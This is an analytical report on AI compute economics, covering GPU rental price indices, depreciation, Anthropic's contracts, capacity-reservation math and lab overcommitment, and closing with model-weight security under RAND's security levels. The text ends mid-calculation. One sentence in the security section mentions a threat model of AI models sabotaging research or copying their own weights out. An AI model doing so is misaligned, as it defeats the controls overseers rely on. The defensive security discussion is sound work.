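The conversion assumes that every contract covers GB200s and measures IT power. CoreWeave hasn't disclosed whether its megawatts are IT power. Even so, its $9.50 is very close to the November price of a B200, which suggests that the November prices are what a buyer pays for a commitment of a few months.

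Contract length explains only part of the range. Nvidia and Microsoft both signed with IREN for five years, yet Nvidia pays nearly twice as much. Nvidia received rights to buy IREN shares, which may have made the higher price acceptable. Microsoft signed in November 2025, when rents were near their lowest. Over five years, Microsoft will pay about $48 million per megawatt for capacity that cost IREN $43–45 million to build, and IREN must also cover power, staff and interest. IREN must therefore be counting on income from the site after Microsoft's contract ends.

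### Why price indices disagree

*H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-October one index put the price of renting an H100 at $2.74 an hour and another at $3.53. The lower figure comes from completed rentals at neoclouds, with larger rentals weighted more heavily and unusually high or low prices adjusted. The higher figure is the median of 36 on-demand prices advertised by 34 providers, taken before the week had finished.

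The two figures could both be accurate, because small customers pay close to the advertised price while large ones negotiate. If one neocloud rented 10,000 H100s to a single customer at $2.60 per GPU-hour, and nine others rented out 100 each at $3.50, the median advertised price would be $3.50 but the average weighted by volume would be $2.67. The transaction index is the better guide to what a lab pays, though it still mostly reflects rentals far smaller than a lab's.

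SemiAnalysis instead surveys neoclouds and their customers. The survey picks up private contracts that never appear on a price page, but it relies on respondents to report their own prices accurately, and sellers may want others to think the market is strong.

EconoTimes calls its November figures "implied" prices but doesn't define the term, which usually means prices that analysts calculate from other prices. CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community* explains the calculation for future rents. If a one-year contract costs $6 an hour and a two-year contract costs $5, the two-year buyer pays a total of $10 for one hour in each year. A buyer who took the one-year contract and then renewed would pay the same total only if the second year cost $4 an hour, so $4 is the implied price for next year.

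The November figures look more like estimates of current rents. EconoTimes gives $6.88 for the H200, close to the going rate of $6.53 that *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) gives for the same week.

The indices can also show prices moving in opposite directions. Parekh cites an index of actual rentals from the data company Ornn, in which the price of an H200 had fallen 16% and that of a B200 about 9% since early November. In the EconoTimes figures, the H200 price rose 14.7% and the B200 price 4.7% in the last week of the month. Prices may have dropped and then partly recovered. But a chip's true rental value is unlikely to jump by 14.7% in a week, so that figure may be based on very few deals.

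### From the 2023 shortage to the 2026 rise

In 2023, companies rushing to copy the success of ChatGPT often paid $4 an hour or more for an H100. Supply then caught up, and by October 2025 an H100 on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour, according to GMT8 Press. Carmen Li, who runs the price data company Silicon Data, recalls in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that prices fell for every chip in 2025 and that people expected them to keep falling forever.

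Instead, prices rose. The one-year H100 price passed $2 by the end of January 2026 and reached $2.35 by the end of March, up 38% in six months. SemiAnalysis compared trying to rent a cluster to trying to buy drugs. In the spring, its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* page showed $2.82 for an H100 and $3.68 for a B200. Blackwell prices rose much further in the autumn, and the B200 price increased 48% between late August and late November.

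The rise may now be ending. In November, SpaceX cut its prices for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. It is also offering about 50,000 H200s for early 2027 at around $5 an hour, after Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on them. On 30 November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. JPMorgan estimated in June that AI chip shipments would grow from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

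### Do GPUs lose their value quickly?

Depreciation, the yearly loss in a machine's value, is the most disputed input in the cost formula. The seller needs $4.40 an hour if a B200 server lasts three years, but only $2.93 if it lasts six. Critics of the AI boom argue that each new generation of chips makes the last one obsolete within two or three years, and that neoclouds assume longer lives to make their profits look better.

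*The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's lenders agreed to a schedule that depreciates its servers evenly to zero over six years. Operators rarely move or resell an installed rack, and CoreWeave's loan agreements restrict it from selling the servers. An old chip's value therefore depends on the rent it earns after its first contract. The owner will accept almost any rent that beats leaving the rack switched off, and the customer won't pay more than it would cost to produce the same computing power another way.

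The evidence from these second contracts is fairly good for the owners. CoreWeave renewed contracts on some of its A100s, which Nvidia released in 2020, for another three years. The H100 is four years old, and its rent has gone up since last autumn. Given the inputs in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, an owner charging $2.95 an hour would still cover all its costs, including electricity. These rents are hard to reconcile with the claim that a GPU is worthless after three years.

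Newer chips have become much more expensive to rent relative to the H100. A B200 rented for about 1.3 times as much as an H100 in spring and 3.2 times as much by late November, while the H100's own price barely changed. These figures come from different indices, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the change is too large to come only from differences in method. The H200 performs the same number of operations per second as the H100 but rents for more than twice as much, perhaps because its extra memory suits large models.

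A shortage also raises the rent on every working chip, whatever its age. The H100's rent fell by more than half between 2023 and late 2025, much as the critics would expect. The 2026 rise shows that old chips can rent for good prices when new ones are scarce, but a surplus in 2027 would be a much harder test of their value.

### The price in Anthropic's SpaceX contract

SpaceX's June prospectus is the rare public document that gives both the price of a lab's contract and the number of GPUs it covers. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, so:

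- 8,760 hours ÷ 12 = 730 hours in an average month
- 325,000 GPUs × 730 hours ≈ 237 million GPU-hours a month
- $1.25 billion ÷ 237 million ≈ $5.27 per GPU-hour

This was well above the market price. A few weeks earlier, the SemiAnalysis index priced a B200 at $3.68 an hour, and many of the chips Anthropic rented were older than the B200. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that the roughly 220,000 GPUs in Colossus 1 include H100s, H200s and GB200s. If Anthropic paid the H100 price of $2.82 for all of these, it would have to pay about $10.40 for each of the remaining 105,000 GPUs it rented to average $5.27.

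Several things make the average hard to interpret:

- The mix of chips is unknown. A GB200 does about two and a half times the work of an H100, so $5.27 could be fair for one and very expensive for the other.
- SpaceX hasn't published what the fee covers. It may include storage, networking, power and staff that a cheaper listing leaves out.
- Anthropic paid a reduced fee in May and June while SpaceX was still adding capacity, so the average applies only from July.
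- The calculation counts every GPU for every hour. Anthropic would pay more for each hour it could use if many of the machines were faulty.
- The capacity may have had technical problems. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays on the network and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. That matters less to Anthropic, which uses the site mainly for inference.

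Anthropic was also paying for speed and for the right to cancel on 90 days' notice. Google accepted the same notice period and agreed to pay SpaceX about $11.46 per GPU-hour, more than twice Anthropic's rate, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Newer chips might explain much of the difference, but neither company has said so.

Outsiders can't repeat the calculation for the October terms because Anthropic disclosed a monthly fee of about $3.1 billion but not the number of GPUs. Parekh writes that large customers such as Anthropic pay SpaceX about $10 to $12 an hour. At that price, the new fee would cover between 354,000 and 425,000 GPUs. So the increase may come mostly from a higher price per chip and less from extra capacity.

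### Does commitment earn a discount?

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, about half of its compute bill. This compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable multi-year compute, according to the November prospectus that Cape Fear Advisors quotes. Anthropic's experience fits only part of the price order that cloud customers usually expect, in which spot instances are cheapest, long commitments come next and on-demand capacity costs the most.

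Anthropic didn't give the size of the premium. If comparable multi-year compute cost half as much, the premium would be $2.5 billion for the quarter. Half is a plausible guess, because CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months cost two to four times as much per megawatt as the five-year contracts with IREN. Anthropic had a reason to stress the premium, which made the quarter's loss look temporary, but the prices its suppliers report support its claim that it paid one.

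A committed customer saves the seller money, as the cost formula shows. But sellers charge what customers will pay, and the market price of a long contract depends mainly on how people expect on-demand prices to change. Suppose on-demand capacity costs $6 an hour this year, and everyone expects it to cost $4 next year and $2 the year after. A three-year contract at $4 an hour would cost the same as renting on demand throughout. The contract price is a third below the current on-demand price, but the customer saves nothing on average. If everyone expected $7 and then $8 instead, the contract would cost $7 an hour, which is more than the current on-demand price.

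In April 2026, Silicon Data found that long contracts were not necessarily cheaper than on-demand capacity, because some companies would pay above the current price to secure future supply (SiliconANGLE, 2026). CoreWeave's A100 customer renewed for three years on terms normally used for one-year contracts, so it got little or no discount for the longer commitment. By autumn, short commitments cost far more per hour than long ones, because buyers needed chips immediately and sellers knew that many more would arrive in 2027.

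Microsoft agreed to its five-year price of $2.30 before rents rose, so comparing it with a short-term price of $9.50 overstates the saving from a long commitment. IREN's recent three-year contracts, at over $4.80, are a better guide for 2026, and they still saved up to half.

Spot instances are often the cheapest option for a few machines, though the advertised discount can exaggerate the saving. A hyperscaler that takes 60% off an H100's list price of $7 to $11 an hour charges $2.80 to $4.40, which is more than the $2.74 that neocloud customers were paying for ordinary rentals. There is no spot price for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. The closest alternative to a long contract is a short-term lease, which was the most expensive option in 2026.

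Cluster size also affects price. Until November, SpaceX charged customers with small clusters about $15 an hour, while its largest customers paid $10 to $12. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports that Elon Musk said on 28 November that deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. Musk was defending his company's prices after reports of a price cut, but his claim is plausible because a lab that needs one large cluster can't make much use of surplus servers scattered across different sites.

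Long contracts lose their advantage when rents fall. A company that signed a three-year contract at $4 an hour in 2023 was paying more than twice the going one-year rate by October 2025. If the chips arriving in 2027 push rents down by as much again, Anthropic's short-term compute could become cheaper than the capacity it has promised to buy into the 2030s.

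## How much capacity to reserve when demand is uncertain

A lab has to decide how much compute to reserve long before it knows how many customers it will have. If it reserves too much, it pays for idle machines, and if it reserves too little, it has to rent more at short-term prices or turn customers away. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who must order the day's copies in advance and can't return unsold ones.

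### The reservation formula

Suppose a lab pays r dollars an hour for each reserved accelerator, used or not, and s dollars an hour for each accelerator it rents short-term as needed.

Each additional reserved accelerator adds r to the hourly bill. It saves s when demand is high enough to need it, because the lab would otherwise rent one short-term, and saves nothing when demand is lower. Its average saving is therefore s times the probability that demand exceeds the number already reserved.

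The lab almost always needs the first accelerators, so they save more than they cost. Later ones sit idle more often. The lab should stop when the next one would save, on average, exactly what it costs:

- s × (chance that demand exceeds the reservation) = r
- chance that demand exceeds the reservation = r ÷ s

Suppose a lab's demand is equally likely to fall anywhere from 100,000 to 500,000 accelerators, with r at $3 and s at $5. The lab should keep reserving until the chance of needing more has dropped to 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. The top 60% of the range spans 240,000 accelerators, so the lab should reserve 500,000 − 240,000 = 260,000.

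| Accelerators reserved | Reserved cost per hour | Average short-term cost per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1.50 million | $1.50 million |
| 100,000 | $0.30 million | $1.00 million | $1.30 million |
| 260,000 | $0.78 million | $0.36 million | $1.14 million |
| 300,000 | $0.90 million | $0.25 million | $1.15 million |
| 400,000 | $1.20 million | $0.06 million | $1.26 million |
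| 500,000 | $1.50 million | $0 | $1.50 million |

The best reservation is below the average demand of 300,000, and the lab should expect demand to exceed it more than half the time. Small errors hardly matter, since reserving 300,000 costs only about 1% more. Uncertainty about demand costs the lab about $2.1 billion a year, because it would pay an average of only $0.90 million an hour if it could know its demand in advance and reserve exactly that.

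If the lab can't get short-term capacity at any price, each missing accelerator costs it the revenue from an hour of service. If that revenue is $12, the lab should accept only a 3 ÷ 12 = 25% chance of running short, so it reserves 400,000 accelerators.

A return of four times the reserved price is plausible. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly seven times what it cost to serve customers, which Kahn puts at $2.4 billion. At that ratio, the lab in the example would reserve about 441,000. But the last customers a lab turns away are probably worth less to it than its average customer.

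The value of s should be the short-term price when the lab runs short, which may be much higher than today's because labs tend to need more compute at the same time, when a new kind of product takes off. If short-term capacity cost $8 in those periods, the lab should reserve 350,000. It should reserve nothing if a glut kept the short-term price below $3 for the whole contract.

### Delivery times, resale and research

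The formula assumes a fixed range of demand, but the range widens the longer a lab waits for its machines. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said that tiny changes in weekly or monthly growth compound into "very, very different outcomes", according to 24/7 Wall St. (2026). Suppose demand could grow by either 15% or 20% a month. After six months, the lab would need 29% more machines at the higher rate than at the lower one. It would need 2.2 times as many after 18 months and 2.8 times as many after two years.

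Deciding how much to reserve is easier for ordinary cloud customers. *Shaved Ice* (2025), a paper on cloud commitments, recommends calculating the best commitment over several forecast periods of different lengths and choosing the lowest. This protects a customer from committing just before a drop in demand. It works because the customer can add to the commitment later, using machines that already exist. A fast-growing lab that followed this rule would always order for its near-term needs and would be short of compute by the time new sites opened.

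Growth makes some ordering mistakes temporary. If demand doubles every year, a lab that orders twice as many machines as it needs will fill them in a year, but it may not be able to pay for them until then.

Selling spare capacity would also reduce the cost of a mistake. If the lab can rent out an idle accelerator for w dollars an hour, the formula becomes:

- chance that demand exceeds the reservation = (r − w) ÷ (s − w)

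If w is $2, the lab in the example should reserve about 367,000 accelerators instead of 260,000. But w is uncertain too, and it will probably be low when the lab most needs to sublet, because weak demand for one lab's models often means weak demand for everyone's. The lab also needs permission to sublet. *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (2025) notes that owners of private GPU clusters resell time on online marketplaces, but that the big cloud vendors don't obviously take part.

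Unlike a newspaper seller with unsold papers, a lab can put spare machines to another use by giving them to its researchers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described this on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, using invented round numbers. In his example, a lab spends $100 billion a year on compute and plans to use half for research and half for inference, with each dollar of inference supporting $3 of revenue. The middle row of the table shows his case, and the other two rows apply the same ratio to lower and higher demand.

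| Revenue customers would bring | Compute for inference | Compute left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $33 billion | $67 billion | None |
| $150 billion, as forecast | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $200 billion | $67 billion | $33 billion | $100 billion |

On this account, a lab that underestimates demand earns unusually high profits, but its research suffers. If it overestimates demand, it loses profit and trains better models. However, extra research compute has diminishing returns. Amodei pointed out that raising research's share of compute from 50% to 70% gives only 1.4 times as much research compute, which improves a model slightly. Research also doesn't bring in cash to pay this year's compute rent.

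### Why the average isn't enough

The formula minimises the average cost, but a lab that goes bankrupt in a bad year cannot benefit from later good years. Amodei gave the example of a lab that expects its revenue to keep growing tenfold a year and orders $1 trillion of compute a year, starting at the end of 2027. If its revenue turned out to be $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save it. The lab would fail if the growth came a year late, even if it was right about the technology.

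According to EconoTimes, Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around growth near the 10th percentile so that it can still pay its suppliers if demand disappoints. A lab that plans this way can still reserve more compute than it would use in a weak year. In the example, the 10th percentile of demand is 140,000 accelerators. At $12 an hour each, they would earn $1.68 million an hour, enough to pay for 560,000 reserved accelerators at $3 an hour. The lab could therefore reserve enough for its highest possible demand and still pay the rent in a bad year.

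High margins make this possible, and they may not last. If competition cut the price of a served hour to $6, revenue in the same weak year would cover only 280,000 accelerators, before wages and other costs. A lab that had reserved 400,000 when the price was $12 would then owe more for them than it earned.

Bankruptcy also shifts part of the loss from a lab's shareholders to its suppliers and lenders. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, but they keep the gains if a large order succeeds, which could tempt a lab to order too much. Lenders protect themselves by charging more or asking for a guarantor, as they did with Anthropic's TPU lease.

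### The fear of being held to ransom

Buyers and sellers also sign long contracts because each fears what the other could demand later. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) is the classic account. In its example, a press owner installs a printing press for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day, which covers $4,000 for the press and $1,500 to run it. The only other publisher nearby would pay $3,500.

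Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim to be short of money and offer just over $3,500 a day. The owner should accept, because the alternatives are worse, and so loses almost $2,000 a day. Economists call this hold-up, and the owner can do it to the publisher too. If the publisher has a newspaper to print tonight and no other press, the owner can falsely claim a breakdown or a maintenance cost and demand more than $5,500.

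The same thing could happen with a data centre. A seller needs $3.22 an hour for a B200 on a five-year contract. Only about $1.00 of that pays for staff, the building and electricity, and the rest repays the cost of the server. Once the servers are running, the owner would rather accept $1.50 than switch them off, so a lab that was the only possible tenant could force the rent down by more than half.

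A lab has just as much to fear if its models already run on a supplier's machines and it has nowhere to move them, because it might pay several times the agreed price to avoid cutting off its customers. SpaceX had the right to end Anthropic's lease and could have used that as a threat when the fee more than doubled between June and October, but no public evidence shows that it did.

A long contract fixes the price before either side becomes dependent on the other. Joskow (1987) tested this in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, using 277 contracts between coal suppliers and American electric utilities. The two sides signed longer contracts when their investments were more specific to each other. The clearest case is a power station next to a coal mine, since neither has another partner nearby.

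Compute fits this pattern only partly. Coal is expensive to move, but a user's request can reach a distant data centre in a fraction of a second. Nvidia's GPUs also suit almost any AI company, so their owner has plenty of other potential customers. SpaceX made this point to the US securities regulator, and its notice period is short, as the theory would predict for machines that are easy to rent out again. But the theory can't explain why Microsoft signed a five-year contract with IREN for the same sort of chip. The need to repay loans explains that contract much better.

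The hold-up argument applies best to investments with few other users. A TPU or Trainium site can serve only customers whose software runs on those chips, and a gas plant built for one campus may have no other buyer for its power. Consistent with this, Anthropic's TPU leases last five years and its power contracts up to 20 years, both longer than its SpaceX lease. Coal contracts became shorter when spot markets gave both sides more alternatives, and compute contracts may also shorten if the supply of rented chips keeps growing.

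Klein and colleagues expected companies to own their most specialised equipment, because no contract can cover every dispute. Google, Meta and SpaceX own theirs. Anthropic couldn't afford to, although its TPU lease is close to ownership because it lasts for most of the chips' useful life. Its suppliers also own shares in it, but this gives it little protection against higher prices. Zinner reports that Anthropic's agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, unless the investor waives the limit. A shareholder with 12% loses at most 12 cents for each extra dollar it charges the lab.

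### Anthropic bought late and OpenAI bought early

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Amodei openly prefers to run short of compute and lose some customers for a while rather than buy too much and wreck Anthropic's margins. In the February interview, he accused unnamed rivals of "YOLOing", or spending recklessly without working through the risks in a spreadsheet.

The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, thought this was hard to reconcile with Amodei's belief that AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses" might arrive within a year or two. He argued that if that were likely, trillions of dollars of compute would be a bargain, especially if a competitor was buying it. Amodei answered that the world couldn't produce that much compute yet, and that a company could believe in the technology and still be ruined if its timing was off by a year.

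OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued the opposite in a post on X in November 2025, saying that having too little compute was both more likely and more dangerous for OpenAI than having too much. OpenAI was already limiting usage and holding back products, and new sites take so long to build that it had to order them early. Altman also suggested that OpenAI might sell computing capacity to other companies, which means he expected w in the formula to be well above zero.

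Demand has so far been closer to Altman's expectations. In December 2025, Amodei said Anthropic's revenue for the next year could be between $20 billion and $50 billion, according to TeamDay's *Dario Amodei on AI's 'Cone of Uncertainty' Problem*. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about $50 billion, the top of that range. A company that had planned for revenue near the bottom of the range would not have had enough compute.

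Anthropic began limiting access at busy times in March, and in April its service was down for an average of about 30 minutes a day, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*. Tech Brew (2026) reported that the downtime drove some business customers to competitors. When Anthropic capped peak usage, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. Later in the year Anthropic used expensive short-term compute to cover its shortfall.

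Even so, underbuying did not stop Anthropic from growing faster than almost any company of its size. It also kept costs low for a while, as Amodei's model predicts. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter, then returned to a loss in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Amodei's model doesn't account for that loss, because in it a lab with too few machines simply does less research. Anthropic instead rented more machines at a premium, which used up some of the profit from having underestimated demand.

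There is less evidence on OpenAI's choice. At the end of 2025 it had nearly 50% more compute than Anthropic, by Epoch AI's median estimates, which helps to explain how it could offer higher limits a few months later. It signed many of its largest contracts in autumn 2025, when GPU rents were close to their lowest, so it may be paying less per hour than Anthropic pays for capacity ordered in 2026, though the prices are private. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and its early orders will look much less wise if its revenue can't keep up.

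SpaceX got the best result from buying ahead, but it had not planned to rent out the capacity. *Industry & Competition* (2026), an analysis on a personal blog, argues that xAI built first and looked for demand later, and that its Grok models never attracted enough users to fill Colossus 1. SpaceX could rent the cluster to Anthropic, a rival, because SpaceX owned the machines and Anthropic had bought too few. A lab that rents its machines from Amazon may not be able to sublet the ones it doesn't need.

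### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic's reserved compute costs the same whether customers use it or not. This helped the company a great deal in the second quarter of 2026, when revenue more than doubled and the compute bill rose much less. The figures below come from Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the 2 November filing, with the first quarter worked out from the half-year totals.

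| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | About $3.3 billion | About 70 cents |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48 cents |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58 cents |

In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its compute spending by $4.3 billion, or about 80 cents for each additional dollar of revenue. Some of the added spending went to research or to capacity that will produce revenue later. Anthropic attributes its $567 million operating loss mainly to the short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

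Anthropic has committed far more money to its suppliers than its customers have committed to it. Kahn reports that about $13.1 billion of its $16.3 billion first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, while Anthropic owes suppliers $70.7 billion in the 12 months to September 2027 alone.

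Amodei argues that business customers are less fickle than consumers, and he may well be right. But software that calls one lab's model can often call another's with modest changes, and some businesses left during the spring outages. A business that pays by usage can also cut its spending in an afternoon without cancelling anything.

Anthropic may have to turn away some revenue. It estimates that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months, or about $1.7–2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policy.

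Anthropic is trying to narrow the gap by offering businesses cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum. These contracts pass some of the risk on to customers, but they also lower the revenue from each hour of compute, and large reservations were safe because that revenue was high.

### Have the labs overcommitted?

Anthropic's growth has started to slow shortly before its largest bills are due. It added $5.4 billion of revenue in the third quarter, down from $6.8 billion in the second, the first such drop on record. Cape Fear Advisors projected revenue for the next four quarters in two cases, one in which growth keeps slowing and one in which revenue keeps rising 47% a quarter. The table compares these projections with the payments due over the same 12 months and adds a case with no growth.

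| Revenue from October 2026 to September 2027 | Total | Payments due per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| No growth from the third quarter | $67.8 billion | $1.04 |
| Growth keeps slowing | $81.7 billion | 87 cents |
| Growth of 47% a quarter | $193.6 billion | 37 cents |

Anthropic therefore has to grow just to pay for the compute it has already ordered. Those payments average about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030. To keep compute at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need to bring in about $202 billion a year, three times its third-quarter rate.

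Several things could go wrong together. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it might have to cut token prices, and cheaper rivals would put pressure on its prices while taking its customers. In a slump, Anthropic would also earn less from spare machines, and Google could defer the funding it has tied to Anthropic's revenue targets just when Anthropic most needed it.

One argument in defence of the contracts is that they require little growth by Anthropic's standards. Revenue would have to triple by the middle of the 2027–2030 period, which means growing by just under 50% a year. Anthropic's revenue grew by almost that much in the third quarter alone, and that quarter was considered disappointing. Anthropic can also leave the SpaceX agreements in spring 2027, and its cash reserves would cover the first year's payments even if revenue stopped growing. In November it set terms to sell up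 to $64.35 billion of shares to the public, alongside a separate $26 billion placement.

The labs can also point to the outages that followed Anthropic's caution in 2025. A lab that cancelled its 2028 orders because of one slower quarter could easily have similar outages.

Anthropic's commitments look manageable for the next year. The later payments are a gamble, and a bigger one than Amodei's February remarks suggest, because Anthropic has signed most of its contracts since then. To satisfy his 10th-percentile rule, it would have to believe there was at least a 90% chance that its revenue would average enough to cover $117 billion a year of compute, plus wages and all other costs. That would take well over 1.7 times its current revenue. The belief is plausible for a company growing this fast, but few companies have ever had the evidence to be so confident three years ahead.

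OpenAI faces a similar test, and its risk is linked to Anthropic's. When SpaceX built more capacity than it could use, Anthropic was short of machines and took the spare ones. If OpenAI and Anthropic have both ordered too much, they will be trying to get rid of spare capacity just when the market's two largest buyers have stopped buying.

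## What protecting model weights requires of a data centre

When a lab reserves a cluster, it also chooses a place to keep its model weights. A thief who copies them avoids the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, the thief needs only some chips and a description of the model's structure, which an expert might work out from the weights.

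Most of the lab's safeguards also don't apply to a stolen copy. Labs screen requests with separate programs and close the accounts of people who misuse a model, but they can do neither when the model runs on someone else's machines. The thief can retrain the copy to stop refusing dangerous requests.

A company can't make stolen weights useless the way it can a stolen password, by changing it. In 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but about a week later someone posted the weights online, and Meta could not get them back. Stolen weights lose commercial value as newer models overtake them, but a model that can help someone build a weapon remains dangerous.

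### RAND's five security levels

Potential attackers range from lone hackers to intelligence agencies. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, including attacks on outdated software, bribery and armed break-ins, and asked experts how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. It then defined a security level (SL) for each class.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
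| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, encrypted transfers, guarded buildings, a record of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Dedicated machines, software that lets staff use weights without copying them, searches for hidden devices |
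| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, audited hardware, tests of employees' integrity |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, mathematical checks of key hardware designs |

Each security level includes the requirements of the levels below it. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND expects a system at SL1 to SL4 to "likely" stop the attackers that its level is meant to stop, but for SL5 it says only that a lab could plausibly claim the system would stop most of the operations it faces.

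Strong security in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. Good encryption won't help if an attacker can bribe an engineer who has the keys, or find an older copy of the weights on a less secure server.

For a data centre, the biggest step is from SL3 to SL4. A lab can get most of the way to SL3 by putting strict controls on how ordinary equipment is used and giving fewer people access to the weights. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, which may mean changing the data centre's setup.

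The evidence for the top levels is weaker too. The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their opinions on the higher levels ranged from the view that SL3's measures would stop every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Public records can't settle the disagreement because the most advanced attacks rarely become public. RAND offered its lists of measures as a starting point for security teams, not a certification standard.

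### Standards since 2024

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, is trying to make it possible for labs to build to SL5, the highest security level, by 2028 or 2029. According to its *About* page, its technical group has about 100 people, including engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data centre operators.

The first draft of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* adds to a general catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It concentrates on work that takes years, such as constructing buildings and buying suitable hardware, because a lab can't do this at short notice once it needs the protection.

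Besides theft by people, the SL5 Task Force's draft *Threat Model* includes AI models that might sabotage research or copy their own weights out of the building. This matters for site design because a model that writes much of a lab's code may have more access than most employees.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies five similar security levels to a lab's research methods, which are harder to contain than weights because an employee can pass one on in a short conversation. For a July 2026 workshop on data centre security, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the Task Force's SL5 work and a framework from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

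### Machines, people and buildings

A lab that wants to meet SL3 needs dedicated machines to store its weights. On a shared machine, a flaw in the barrier between customers' software could expose the weights to another customer. Renting a whole building adds protection because the lab then has a say in who enters and what they bring in.

Physical access matters because small devices can do a lot of damage. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. At SL3, guards or locks protect the data centre at all times, and staff regularly search it for intruders and unauthorised devices. At SL4, nobody may bring a device near the machines that hold the weights. At SL5, even authorised staff can't be alone with those machines.

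The highest security level also affects how the building is constructed. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture* draws on the rules for rooms where American agencies handle their most secret intelligence. These rules cover the perimeter and "emanations", the electromagnetic signals from equipment that a nearby spy might be able to read. A lab that only wants to protect its weights would need fewer of these rules than one that also fears sabotage or the theft of research ideas.

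A lab also has to limit its own staff's access to the weights. Anthropic published a list of planned controls in October 2024. Employees would get access to weights only temporarily, after giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval. Most researchers would use tools that never expose the weights directly. Anthropic also planned to put fake weights on its systems that would trigger an alarm if anyone accessed them.

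RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought a lab could not be secure unless the number fell to a few dozen or fewer, while others called this unnecessary or impractical. Tools like Anthropic's make the number less important, because a researcher who can run a model but not copy it is much less of a risk.

The lab also has to know that its machines are running the software it expects. Firmware, the low-level software built into a device, starts before the operating system and can hide an intruder from it. With secure boot, a machine checks the digital signature of each piece of start-up software before running it and refuses anything altered. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports that a 2026 specification from ETSI, a European standards body, supports secure boot and bans remote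 access to accounts with full control of a machine. SL4 goes further by requiring an audit of the source code in the hardware.

Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but chips have to decrypt them before they can use them. RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) therefore includes confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted for longer and shields it from the machine's operator.

Every copy of the weights needs all this protection, so labs have good reason to keep few copies. But in *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force said some researchers still sometimes kept weights on their laptops. Training also creates copies. The 100,000-GPU job in the earlier example saves a checkpoint every 5.5 minutes, or about 260 a day, and each contains the weights at that point in training. The lab has to delete old checkpoints or guard them like the finished model.

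These requirements give labs another reason to sign long leases. Inspecting a site, replacing its hardware and vetting its staff could take up much of a 90-day notice period, and a landlord has little reason to build special walls for a tenant who might soon leave.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

The size of model weights helps the defender. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that nobody can memorise a terabyte or read it out over the phone. Llama 3 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and the largest models need several terabytes.

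A site can use this by limiting the speed at which data leaves. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so:

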